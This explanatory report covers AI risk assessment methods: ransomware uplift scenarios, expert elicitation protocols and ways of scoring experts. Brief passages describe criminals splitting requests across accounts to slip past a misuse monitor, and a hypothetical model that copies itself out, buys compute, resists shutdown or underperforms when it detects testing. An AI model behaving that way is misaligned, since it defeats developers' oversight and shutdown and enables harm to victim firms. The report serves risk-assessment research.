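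The SaferAI model counts an attack as a failure unless every step succeeds, so it leaves out milder outcomes. If a gang steals a firm's customer records but fails to lock its files, the theft adds nothing to the estimated damage. The team acknowledges that treating each step as either a success or a failure is a strong assumption. They considered drawing a detailed attack tree for one typical network but decided against it because no single network could represent all small firms, data at that level are sparse, and experts would have had too many numbers to estimate.

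Both kinds of tree are built around things that fail, such as a backup or an alarm. Accidents can also happen when every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for such cases, and Touzet and colleagues include it among the classical methods they adapt to AI. The analyst names the losses to prevent and draws a diagram showing who controls what and what information they act on. For each control action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if someone omits it, takes it when they should not, takes it too early or too late, or ends it at the wrong time. Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could happen.

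Suppose a developer watches for criminal use of its model with an automated monitor that flags suspicious accounts and a human reviewer who suspends them. The reviewer might never suspend a gang's account, might suspend a firm's own defenders during an attack, might act only after the gang has its code, or might lift a suspension too soon. The first failure could happen if the gang spread its work over ten accounts and asked for a harmless-looking piece from each. The monitor would apply its rules correctly but flag nothing to the reviewer, and the gang would get its ransomware. Giving the monitor information that links accounts would fix this. STPA does not produce probabilities, so an assessor who found this route would add it to the scenario and estimate its probability separately.

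### When to stop splitting a step

An analyst could divide "run malicious code" into dozens of techniques. Smaller steps are often easier to estimate, they show where a defence would help most, and they are easier to match with a benchmark, since benchmarks usually test narrow skills. Murray and colleagues keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step and the model captures every way in which AI could affect it. Their other rules limit the splitting:

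- Leave out steps that help the attacker but are not necessary.
- Leave out a step if an earlier one already covers the same way of failing.
- Avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path.
- Keep a step whole if there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how.

In the cyber report, the team also left steps whole if they nearly always succeed, because splitting them would barely change the result. They did split the final stage of the ransomware attack into two separate estimates, because a language model is little help in locking files but might help write the threats that follow.

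Under the rule against overlap, the team left out one of the 14 tactics, evading the firm's defences, because the chances of running code and spreading through the network already reflect it. Counting it again, at 80% for instance, would have wrongly cut the success rate from 6.4% to 5.1%.

Splitting a scenario into too many steps causes other problems. An expert estimating how often a gang gets in can draw on general experience of break-ins, including methods nobody has listed, but once the analyst lists specific methods, the estimate omits the rest. Experts estimating small steps may also picture different attacks, so the combined numbers may not describe any attack that could really happen. Small errors in the same direction compound, so if the estimates for all nine steps are 10% too low, their product is 61% too low.

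### Setting and checking the baseline

For the baseline, Murray and colleagues assume that any AI the attackers have could not solve even the study's easiest benchmark task. They rely on figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly from the two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI. This is a problem for later assessments, because newer data increasingly include AI's effects and older data describe gangs and defences that have changed. The Cl0p group, for example, was known for both stealing and locking data but now increasingly just steals it.

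Failed attacks are the hardest to count because criminals don't publish them and victims may not notice them. One source reports 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. The team assumes that the 700 affiliates are made up of about 3,000 people, so each person would have made about 160,000 attempts that year. The source was probably counting every phishing email or scan. The team counts an attempt only when someone tries to exploit a flaw, and it found no direct data on such attempts.

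One specialist reviewed each baseline model, and the team usually accepted the suggested changes. But a reviewer who starts from a finished model may stay too close to its numbers. The team suggests that several experts could instead build models independently and then reconcile them, though this would cost more.

To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent the scenario to one reviewer. The reviewer disputed all three. The team concluded that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risks.

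The team had warned the reviewer that the scenario might contain false values. They had raised the estimated chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85%, which the reviewer called "probably a little high", suggesting 60% instead. They had also raised the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, which the reviewer again found a little high. The reviewer objected firmly only to the largest change, a cut from 90% to 25% in the chance of gathering the data. Yet the two increases would together have raised the attack's success rate from 6.4% to 14%. The published log covers only the false values, so it does not show how often the reviewer objected to genuine ones. The check shows that review can catch errors, but one reviewer and three changes are too few to measure how reliably it does so.

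### Scenarios that resist numbers

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it, is much harder to estimate than ransomware. It cannot happen without AI, so there is no baseline risk to start from, and there is no record of past cases from which to estimate each step. Murray and colleagues believe their method could extend to loss of control, but they have tested the method in depth only on cybercrime.

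The scenario-based tiers in the Oxford memo do not require a probability. An assessor might write a scenario in which a model copies itself to outside servers, earns money to pay for computing power and resists attempts to shut it down. A model that did all of this in tests would go in the top tier, and one that only copied itself would go in a lower tier. The assessor still has to decide beforehand which steps count, and a model that detects that it is being tested may perform below its ability.

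*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers another option, which is to estimate in wide bands. It builds on probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace sequences of failures and estimate how likely and how harmful each one is. Assessors find scenarios by going through a list of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and surroundings, and the parts of society it could affect. They look for harm the system could do by succeeding at something dangerous as well as by making mistakes, then trace paths forward from the system and backward from the harm.

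The assessor puts each scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. The lowest severity band starts at one death or $10 million in damage, the third at 700 deaths or $7 billion, and the highest at 500 million deaths. Most likelihood bands span a factor of ten. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. A global catastrophe with a chance between one in a million and one in 100,000 gets level 7, as does a harm in the third severity band with a chance above one in ten.

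Such bands suit a risk whose likelihood nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten, but they are too coarse for the ransomware decision. In the invented example from the first section, the new model raised expected losses from $20 million to $48 million a year. Both figures fall in the lowest severity band. Some losses of this size are almost certain, so both figures get level 4 and the result would not show the increase.

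Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. When assessors still disagree after discussion, the method keeps the highest well-justified estimate, and the final report shows the worst scenario in each category. These rules guard against underestimation, but adding assessors or scenarios can raise the reported risk level even if the system has not changed. The method exists as a spreadsheet in early user testing, so there is little evidence yet on how consistently different teams would apply it.

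People's reactions are hard to write into a tree, so tabletop exercises have participants take roles and make decisions as a scenario unfolds. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Teams acted as governments and AI companies developing ever more powerful systems. The facilitators saw races between the teams destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity was crucial, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

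These findings come from the facilitators' experience, and the rules shape what can happen in a game. If an agreement collapsed in half the sessions, it would not follow that a real agreement had a 50% chance of collapsing. An exercise is better suited to finding steps that a scenario has left out. For instance, assessors who saw one team steal another's model could add theft to a loss-of-control scenario that had assumed the original developer would stay in charge of the model.

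Touzet and colleagues compared five established industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine probabilistic assessment with firm guarantees against events that society considers unacceptable. AI developers cannot yet give such guarantees, because the inner workings of their models come from training rather than part-by-part design. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that developers could prove safe.

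### The risk outside the chosen scenarios

Ideally, a decision-maker would compare the total risk with a limit. Murray and colleagues accept that they cannot supply that total, because they had to give up breadth to make each scenario detailed enough to estimate. The ransomware baseline implies $104 million a year, about 0.02% of the $500 billion that Anterola and colleagues cite for worldwide cybercrime damage, so even nine such scenarios could leave out most of the harm.

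Each scenario also has gaps. Models of this kind normally include a "leak" term, a small probability that the attacker succeeds by a route nobody has listed, but the team set it to zero for simplicity. If the listed routes give a 58% chance of getting in and unlisted ones add an independent 10% chance, the overall chance is about 62%. Scenarios can also understate rare, enormous losses. The experts estimate average damage and their uncertainty about that average, and they can easily give too little weight to an attack that costs thousands of times more than usual.

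These omissions all lower the sum of the scenarios relative to the true risk, so the sum is closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate. It could still be too high, because the models leave out new defences that firms might adopt in response to AI, and because a gang that switches from large victims to small ones could be counted in two scenarios.

Some remedies are straightforward. Assessors can restore the leak term and model extreme losses separately, as the team recommends. A broad search like the one by Wisakanto and colleagues can find types of harm that a list based on past incidents would miss. Cheaper estimates, perhaps from language models, would let assessors cover more scenarios.

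The team proposes setting thresholds by working out what share of a wider category each scenario represents and scaling the limit accordingly. The ransomware scenario covers about ten of the 80 groups that attack firms of this size. If society would accept at most $30 million a year in extra losses from all 80, the limit for this scenario would be one-eighth of that, or $3.75 million. This assumes that AI helps all 80 groups equally. If it helps gangs that send phishing emails more than gangs that exploit software flaws, a model could stay under the $3.75 million limit while total losses went well over $30 million.

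Scaling cannot cover attacks with no past counterpart. Specialists told Murray and colleagues that AI agents might one day attack self-driving cars with AI-driven worms, in which case the attacker, the target and the method would all be new. The team leaves such cases out, arguing that they probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That argument covers only those 12 months, so assessors would have to choose their scenarios again at least once a year.

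## Running an expert panel

SaferAI based the baseline for its ransomware scenario largely on past incidents. There are no past incidents involving an unreleased model, so its developer has to ask people who understand such attacks whether the model would raise a gang's chance of running malicious code from 50% to 55% or to 80%.

An expert panel is a procedure for catching errors that could go unnoticed in a single specialist's estimate, such as a misreading of the question or a wish for a particular answer. The most detailed instructions for the kind of panel SaferAI uses come from conservation science, where decisions often cannot wait for data. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) covers the process from the first draft of a question to the final report.

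### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Panels differ most in whether the experts talk to each other and whether they have to agree. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, compare five procedures for use in healthcare decisions, including these three:

| Procedure | Do the experts meet? | Is consensus the aim? | Source of the final figure |
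|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | No, they see only summaries of each other's answers | Usually | Answers from the last round |
| IDEA | Yes, in person or remotely | No | Average of private second estimates |
| SHELF | Yes, usually in one room | Yes | A distribution the group agrees on |

The Delphi method has no settled definition of consensus. For single values, studies have used thresholds from 51% to 80% agreement. A version from the European Food Safety Authority avoids the problem by averaging the answers after a fixed number of rounds. The 2015 review *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* counts reduced social pressure as a major strength of the method.

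SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a package of documents, templates and software that Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield. A facilitator first helps each expert make an individual estimate. The facilitator then guides the group as it shares information and works towards a consensus, an approach that Gosling (2018), in *SHELF*, calls behavioural aggregation. If the experts still disagree, the facilitator asks them how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views.

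The IDEA protocol combines Delphi's private estimates with a group discussion. Experts each make a first estimate in private, then discuss the estimates to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. They don't have to agree, and each gives a second estimate in private afterward.

IDEA helps with the ransomware decision because it keeps disagreement visible. If half the panel thinks the model barely helps a gang and the other half thinks it doubles the gang's success rate, the developer needs to know that. A SHELF group would have to express both views in one distribution. A Delphi panel would preserve the split, but an expert who had misread the question might keep misreading it in every round.

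### Writing a question with one meaning

A small pilot that SaferAI ran before its ransomware study showed how much a question can leave open. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked participants how likely a cybercrime group was to succeed in creating malware with a language model if a given Cybench task was the hardest the model could solve. The participants wanted to know how well the victim was defended, how good the criminals were at using language models, and how long the criminals had. They also made different assumptions about whether the model could solve the task once or consistently, and in one attempt or several.

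The team's later methodology paper closes some of these gaps. Murray and colleagues specify that the model solves the named task, and easier ones, more than nine times out of ten, and mostly fails at anything harder. The criminals have full access to it, so the experts do not also have to guess how often its safeguards would stop them. A question for the ransomware scenario might read:

> Imagine 100 attempts during 2027 in which a ten-person criminal group has already broken into a firm with 75 to 250 employees and reasonable basic security. The group has full access to a model that reliably solves task X and everything easier, but nothing harder. In how many of the 100 attempts will the group run malicious code?

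Asking for a count out of 100 follows the conservation guide, which describes frequencies as less ambiguous than probabilities. The question is also factual. Asking "Would the model be too dangerous to release?" would mix the experts' estimates of harm with their views on how much harm is acceptable.

The guide recommends that at least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, review the draft. Even careful review can miss ambiguous questions. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The agencies that collect the data had checked the questions, but two still turned out to be ambiguous, and the answers to them varied widely.

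### Choosing the experts

Organisers tend to choose experts by reputation, which was a poor guide to accuracy in the reef study. Its 76 participants made their predictions in 2016, and the researchers later compared 13 of the predictions with measurements. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. People whose peers had recommended them as experts did not do detectably better than people recommended as novices, though only 13 recommended experts and six recommended novices took part.

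Relying on a group was safer than relying on an individual. After discussion, six of the eight groups, each with five to nine members, were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. The averaged answers of all 58 people who completed both rounds were no more accurate than those of the average small group.

These results may not carry over fully to AI. Reef scientists had years of monitoring data to consult, while nobody has measured how much an unreleased model helps a gang. Averaging also cancels errors only when they differ. If every panel member overrates what a hacking benchmark shows, averaging their estimates won't correct the mistake. Hemming and colleagues therefore advise organisers to recruit people who differ in age, gender, background and specialism, as a stand-in for different ways of thinking. A ransomware panel might include someone who cleans up after attacks,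 a professional security tester and a researcher who studies criminal markets, because estimating the number of gangs takes more than technical knowledge.

The guide recommends 10 to 20 participants. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists for its ransomware panel and nine accepted, a group that Murray and colleagues call a convenience sample. People who give up weeks of their time to estimate AI risk may take that risk more seriously than those who decline. An organiser could test for this by putting one short question to everyone who declines and comparing their answers with the panel's.

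Experts may also have a stake in the result. An employee of the developer might benefit from a low estimate and a seller of security software from a high one. Soares and colleagues warn that even people without a formal conflict of interest can favour evidence that fits their beliefs. Panel members should declare their employers, funding and investments before the first round, so that the analyst can recalculate the result without anyone who has a large stake. SaferAI's pilot included one of the paper's authors as a participant, but it put people from the same organisation in different groups.

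### What to put in the briefing pack

The experts need a statement of the purpose, a consent form, a timetable, instructions and some practice questions. At an opening meeting, the organiser explains that they may consult any source and anyone outside the panel, but may not consult each other until the discussion begins.

The two sets of instructions differ on when to give experts background data. Hemming and colleagues would withhold most of it until after the first estimates, because people anchor on numbers they have seen, even irrelevant ones. SaferAI gives its experts as much as it can from the start, including incident reports and the baseline. This is reasonable, since experts need to know the starting point to estimate a change, but they can also anchor on it. The pilot's baseline was 25%, and after discussion of the easiest task, all seven published estimates lay between 25.5% and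 30%. The experts may have been right that such a weak model would hardly help, or they may have anchored on the baseline. Withholding the baseline from half the panel in the first round would help to show which explanation is right.

### The four-part question

For each quantity, IDEA experts give four numbers in a fixed order:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. their best guess
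4. their confidence, in per cent, that the true value lies between the first two

An expert who starts with a best guess tends to set limits too close to it. Starting with the extremes makes the expert think about how the value could be very low or very high. Asking for "plausible" limits discourages useless answers such as 0 to 100%. An experiment by Speirs-Bridge and others (2010), cited by Hemming and colleagues, found that experts were less overconfident when they stated their own level of confidence than when the organiser set one for them.

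An expert's confidence in a range should normally be at least 50%. A lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth is more likely to be outside the range than inside it, which people rarely believe. If an expert gives ranges at 70% confidence for ten similar questions, about seven of the ranges should contain the truth.

Because each expert picks a different confidence level, the ranges are not directly comparable. The analyst rescales them to a common level, usually 80% or 90%:

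new lower end = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper end = B + (U − B) × S/C

To convert an expert's range to a common confidence level, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by the common level divided by the expert's confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess for the success rate is 30%, with a range from 20% to 50% held at 60% confidence. To convert this to 90%, the analyst multiplies each distance by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower side grows from 10 points to 15 and the upper side from 20 to 30, giving a range from 15% to 60%. If the calculation gives an impossible value, such as a probability below zero, the analyst cuts the range off at the limit.

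This is only a rough conversion. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve on each side of the best guess, going from 60% to 90% confidence would stretch the range by a factor of about 1.95, giving roughly 10% to 69%. The formula can therefore make experts look more certain than they are. Experts use it to compare their answers during the discussion, and they should change any rescaled range that misstates their view. For its final calculation, SaferAI instead fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers.

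### From first estimates to a group figure

In a remote panel, experts have about two weeks to make their first estimates. The analyst then looks for mistakes, such as 0.3 in a box meant for percentages, and checks them with the expert who made them. The analyst then sends everyone a graph of all the estimates under code names, along with the written reasons.

The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value so high or so low. SaferAI gave this job to superforecasters, people with exceptional records in predicting events. They can question an expert's reasoning without being ransomware specialists.

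Discussion is especially good at exposing misunderstandings. In one reef group, all but one of the experts thought that a standard two-minute survey would find, on average, at most 0.5 crown-of-thorns starfish. The remaining expert's estimate was so high that it raised the group's average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

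Discussion can also make people conform, for instance when a famous colleague speaks first. IDEA limits this by collecting private estimates before and after the discussion, and by not asking for agreement. The reef researchers saw little sign of conformity. Participants typically changed only three of their 13 best guesses, and of the 44 people who changed any, 36 became more accurate overall. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

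Code names do little to keep panelists anonymous once they defend their estimates aloud. In the reef study, participants sent written comments to the facilitator, who circulated them daily for ten days. This method would suit a ransomware panel that included both a senior official and that official's junior staff, though a written exchange is slower and may leave some questions unresolved.

After the second private estimates, the analyst usually averages the experts' best guesses, lower ends and upper ends separately. This can hide disagreement. If one expert gives a range of 10–20% and another gives 60–70%, the averaged range is 35–45%, which neither of them believes. Combining their full probability distributions would keep both possibilities. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that in tests on 73 earlier panels, averaging the ranges performed poorly compared with combining distributions.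 They still recommend averaging for its simplicity until someone has tested the alternatives within IDEA, and they tell organisers to publish every expert's second estimate next to the average. The analyst can also weight the experts unequally, based on their answers to seed questions.

### SaferAI's two-hour pilot

The pilot tested whether a panel could turn a benchmark result into a probability. In its scenario, criminals send targeted emails to get into a large American company, install malware and steal data or money. The panel estimated only the chance that the criminals would succeed at one step, developing and deploying the malware.

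Murray and colleagues chose five Cybench tasks that had taken the fastest human teams from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted, nine attended and seven stayed to the end. The researchers then excluded two who had misread the question, which left five people's answers for the harder tasks.

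The experts worked in two groups, whose average second estimates for the first four tasks were as follows:

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A reasoned that many gangs have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that benchmark tasks were tidy and isolated, while real malware development involves many connected problems. They also thought few criminals would know how to get the best out of a model. If nothing else in the attack changed, expected harm would rise by about a third under Group B's last estimate and more than double under Group A's.

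The members of each group largely agreed with each other. If SaferAI had run only one group, it would have reported a fairly clear answer without knowing that other specialists would reach a very different one. Running two separate groups is therefore a useful check on conformity, though these groups were tiny. On the harder tasks, Group A had three members and Group B had two. The researchers suggest treating Group B's estimates as a conservative lower bound, but agreement between two people is weak support for any bound.

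The individual answers had problems too. One expert's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75% to 30% after five minutes of discussion. The expert seems to have corrected a misunderstanding rather than responded to new evidence. Another gave a lower estimate for the third task than for the second because the third was tedious and required less creativity. That is a reasonable view of the task, but a model that can solve the third task can also solve the second, so it should be at least as useful to a gang. SaferAI now tells its experts to consider everything such a model could do, not just the named task.

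Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimates with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Shuffling the tasks would reduce this pressure but make inconsistent answers more likely.

Overall, the panel thought that early-2025 models would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to saturate Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. Models can now saturate Cybench, so the second, wider range applies. More benchmark tasks of the same kind would not narrow it, because the experts disagreed about what such tasks show. The researchers recommend measuring the step more directly, for instance with an uplift study.

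### The ransomware panel

For the full study, SaferAI replaced the two-hour workshop with two rounds of estimates that the nine experts completed in their own time, with an online discussion in between. The scenario had ten risk factors and each benchmark supplied five tasks, so an expert could face 50 estimates per round. Each estimate required four numbers, for a total of up to 200, plus written reasons. (The team's methodology paper cites this study under Barrett's name, but the published report lists Murray first.)

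The conservation guide advises asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day, since tired experts give careless answers or drop out. In the reef study, 18 of the 76 participants left after the first round, mostly because they had too much other work. The researchers recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people per group to allow for dropouts. They also advise leaving out the first estimates of people who withdraw, since including them made the groups slightly less accurate.

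SaferAI dealt with expert fatigue by spreading the work over weeks or months. Dividing the questions among several panels would have reduced the load further, but the team wanted the same people throughout because estimating one step helps experts estimate the next. SaferAI has also experimented with using language models in place of experts.

Another way to reduce the work was to skip any factor with a baseline probability of at least 85%, on the grounds that AI could not raise it much. This is reasonable for a single step but less so when several steps are combined. Four of the nine steps in the ransomware scenario start at 85% or 90%. If AI made all four certain to succeed, the success rate of the whole attack would rise by about 70%, but the panel's estimates would not include that increase.

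The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Disagreement over quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while disagreement over probabilities stayed about the same. Part of the reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 100%, while damage estimates have no upper limit. Even so, a developer with money for one more study might learn more from researching how many criminals there are and how much they earn than from testing the model's hacking skill again.

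Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. An expert who knows that most colleagues disagree has some reason to be less certain. For each expert, the team calculated a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the average. A value of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always widened as the distance grew, and a value near 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

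The team concluded that some experts adjust their uncertainty appropriately and others may be systematically over- or underconfident. But an expert who sticks to a narrow range far from the group may be overconfident or may know something the others don't, and the whole group could be wrong. Estimates in dollars also have wider ranges and larger gaps than estimates in percentages, so pooling the two without a common scale would raise the correlation between range and gap, even for an expert who ignored the group. Only questions with known answers can show whether an expert's ranges are the right width.

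Two experts' answers stood out. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, which would mean AI made the attackers much worse off. The team suspects this expert overlooked the baseline. The other gave the same estimate for all five tasks linked to one factor. This expert may have been tired, or may have concluded that the benchmark has no bearing on that factor. These explanations call for different treatment, and the simplest way to find out which is right is to ask the expert before the second round.

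Estimates rose more steeply across the five BountyBench tasks than across the five Cybench tasks. The experts may have found BountyBench more relevant to the steps it informed, or its tasks may have covered a wider range of difficulty. The study cannot separate the two explanations.

### Ranking risks instead of filling in a scenario

A panel can also compare many risks at once. In an early example, EFSA's *Delphi Study on Food Safety Priorities* began with 88 experts from 30 countries, who proposed 240 topics to be rated in later rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks by likely severity over the next five years. They also judged who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for addressing it.

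The experts spread their probabilities over five levels of severity. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations continued their present practices. The highest probability was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

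Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. Two experts who gave a risk the same rating may have had different harms in mind, since a million deaths and $100 billion are very different. The 95% confidence interval around the 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, but it measures uncertainty about the panel's average opinion. Recruiting more experts would narrow the interval without necessarily bringing the average closer to the truth.

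Many of the experts also co-wrote the paper, and some may work for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI. The core research team declared no competing interests, and nobody with such an interest took part in the design or analysis. The answers were anonymous and appear only as totals, which limits any one person's influence but would not remove a bias that many experts shared. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the data or their interpretation.

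The ranking cannot provide a number for the invented ransomware scenario. It groups cyberattacks with biological and autonomous weapons, and its "substantial" level covers financial losses from $1 million to $100 million. Like the severity bands of Wisakanto and colleagues, that level is too wide to show the increase in the scenario. A broad panel like this one is more useful earlier, when a developer or regulator is deciding which risks deserve a detailed scenario and a panel of specialists.

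## Calibrating and weighting expert judgments

The organiser of the ransomware panel gets nine answers to each question and cannot check any of them, because nobody yet knows how much the new model will help criminals. But the organiser can test the same nine experts on seed questions, which are questions about other quantities in their field whose values the organiser already knows, and give more weight to the experts who do well.

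Experts should be both well calibrated and informative. They are well calibrated if about nine in ten of their 90% ranges contain the truth, and informative if their ranges are narrow. A specialist who puts every success rate between 0 and 100% is always right but provides no useful information. A specialist who gives a range of 30% to 32% is useful only if ranges that narrow usually contain the truth.

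A panel can agree closely and still be wrong. Suppose each expert's error has a typical size σ, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation ρ. The typical error of the average of n experts is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the experts' errors are independent, averaging nine estimates cuts the typical error to a third of σ, the typical error of one expert. If the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.5, averaging nine cuts it only to 75% of σ, and averaging a thousand would still leave it at about 71%. Some correlation is likely because ransomware specialists read the same incident reports and try the same AI models. Correlated errors also bring their answers closer together, which makes the panel look more certain than it should.

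Before the panel starts, experts can do calibration training, in which they give 90% ranges for a batch of questions, see how many ranges contained the truth, and try again. An imaginary bet can expose overconfidence. The trainee chooses between winning $100 if the truth lies in the stated range and a lottery ticket with a 90% chance of winning $100. Anyone who prefers the ticket should widen the range. Most people start out overconfident. Training helps, but research going back to the 1970s suggests that the gain is limited.

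General-knowledge questions are fine for practice but are a poor way to choose between specialists. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment that compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. The teachers were clearly better calibrated and more informative on technical questions, but the two groups did about equally well on questions outside the teachers' field.

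### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to score experts on seed questions is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991. For each of N seed questions, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, which are the values the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. These values define four intervals, which should contain the truth with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

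The analyst counts how often the truth fell in each interval and turns the counts into shares, s. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the statistic that compares the two:

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

An interval that never contained the truth adds zero to the sum. If the expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, T roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, because any three of the shares determine the fourth. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a T at least as large as the observed value.

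Here are two hypothetical experts who each answered ten questions:

| Where the truth fell | Expected share | Expert A: count | A: s ln(s/p) | Expert B: count | B: s ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 3 | 0.538 |
| 5th to 50th | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 | 2 | −0.162 |
| 50th to 95th | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 | 2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95th | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 3 | 0.538 |
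| Sum | | | 0.044 | | 0.751 |
| T (20 × the sum) | | | 0.89 | | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | | | 0.83 | | 0.002 |

Expert B's 90% ranges missed the true value on six of the ten questions, which would very rarely happen to a calibrated expert. Expert A's ranges missed only twice. Expert A's score of 0.83 is the highest possible on ten questions, because the ideal counts of 0.5 and 4.5 are not whole numbers.

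Analysts conventionally treat a score below 0.05 as a sign of poor calibration, but with ten seed questions only gross errors produce a score that low. An expert whose ranges miss four times in ten, with counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2, still scores 0.10. One who gives absurdly wide ranges and gets counts of 0, 5, 5 and 0 scores 0.55. Even so, when Calleo rescored 453 experts from 45 published studies, which used between 7 and 21 seed questions each, 75.1% of them fell below 0.05.

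### From scores to weights

Because very wide ranges can earn a good calibration score, Cooke added an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's figures and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If r is the fraction of this range that each of an expert's four intervals takes up, the information score is the average over all questions of

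Σ p ln(p/r)

Suppose the extended range for one question runs from 0 to 100. Expert A gives 10, 30 and 60 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles and gets an information score of 0.41. Expert B gives 25, 30 and 37 and scores 1.62, because B puts 90% of the probability into 12% of the range.

Each expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. If the scores above are typical of all ten questions, the products are about 0.34 for A and 0.003 for B, so A gets 99% of the weight. B's information score cannot offset B's low calibration score, because information scores vary much less between experts than calibration scores do. Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016) explain in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* that this is deliberate, so that confidence cannot make up for inaccuracy.

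The analyst combines the experts' judgments by taking a weighted average of their whole probability distributions. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the value whose combination has the highest product.

### Seed questions that share a cause

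The calibration score assumes that an expert's results on different seed questions are independent. In one of the studies that Calleo re-examined, 15 experts answered 21 questions about political violence, eight of which asked for the number of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016. A worldwide surge in terrorism would have pushed all eight correct answers towards the top of the experts' ranges or beyond, and an expert who failed to foresee it would have looked wrong eight times.

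All 15 experts had calibration scores below 0.001, and the usual procedure gave 98% of the weight to the least badly calibrated one. Calleo estimated that the 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones, though other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 8 to 15. Correcting for this raised the top expert's score to 0.047 and reduced that expert's weight to 85%, but the panel as a whole still looked poorly calibrated.

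The simplest correction replaces N in the formula for T with the effective number of questions. If the ten questions in the example carried as much information as five independent ones, Expert B's T would halve to 7.5 and the score would rise from 0.002 to about 0.06, just above the conventional limit. A developer should therefore hesitate to exclude anyone from a ransomware panel for a low score on ten questions about ransomware in ten countries.

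### The dispute over performance weights

Performance weights usually beat equal weights on the seed questions themselves. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights did better in 32 of 33 professional studies. This is limited evidence for them, because the analysts had used the same questions to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning* raises the same objection to an earlier comparison, in which Cooke's method won 44 of 45 cases, and adds that the comparison measured success with Cooke's own formula.

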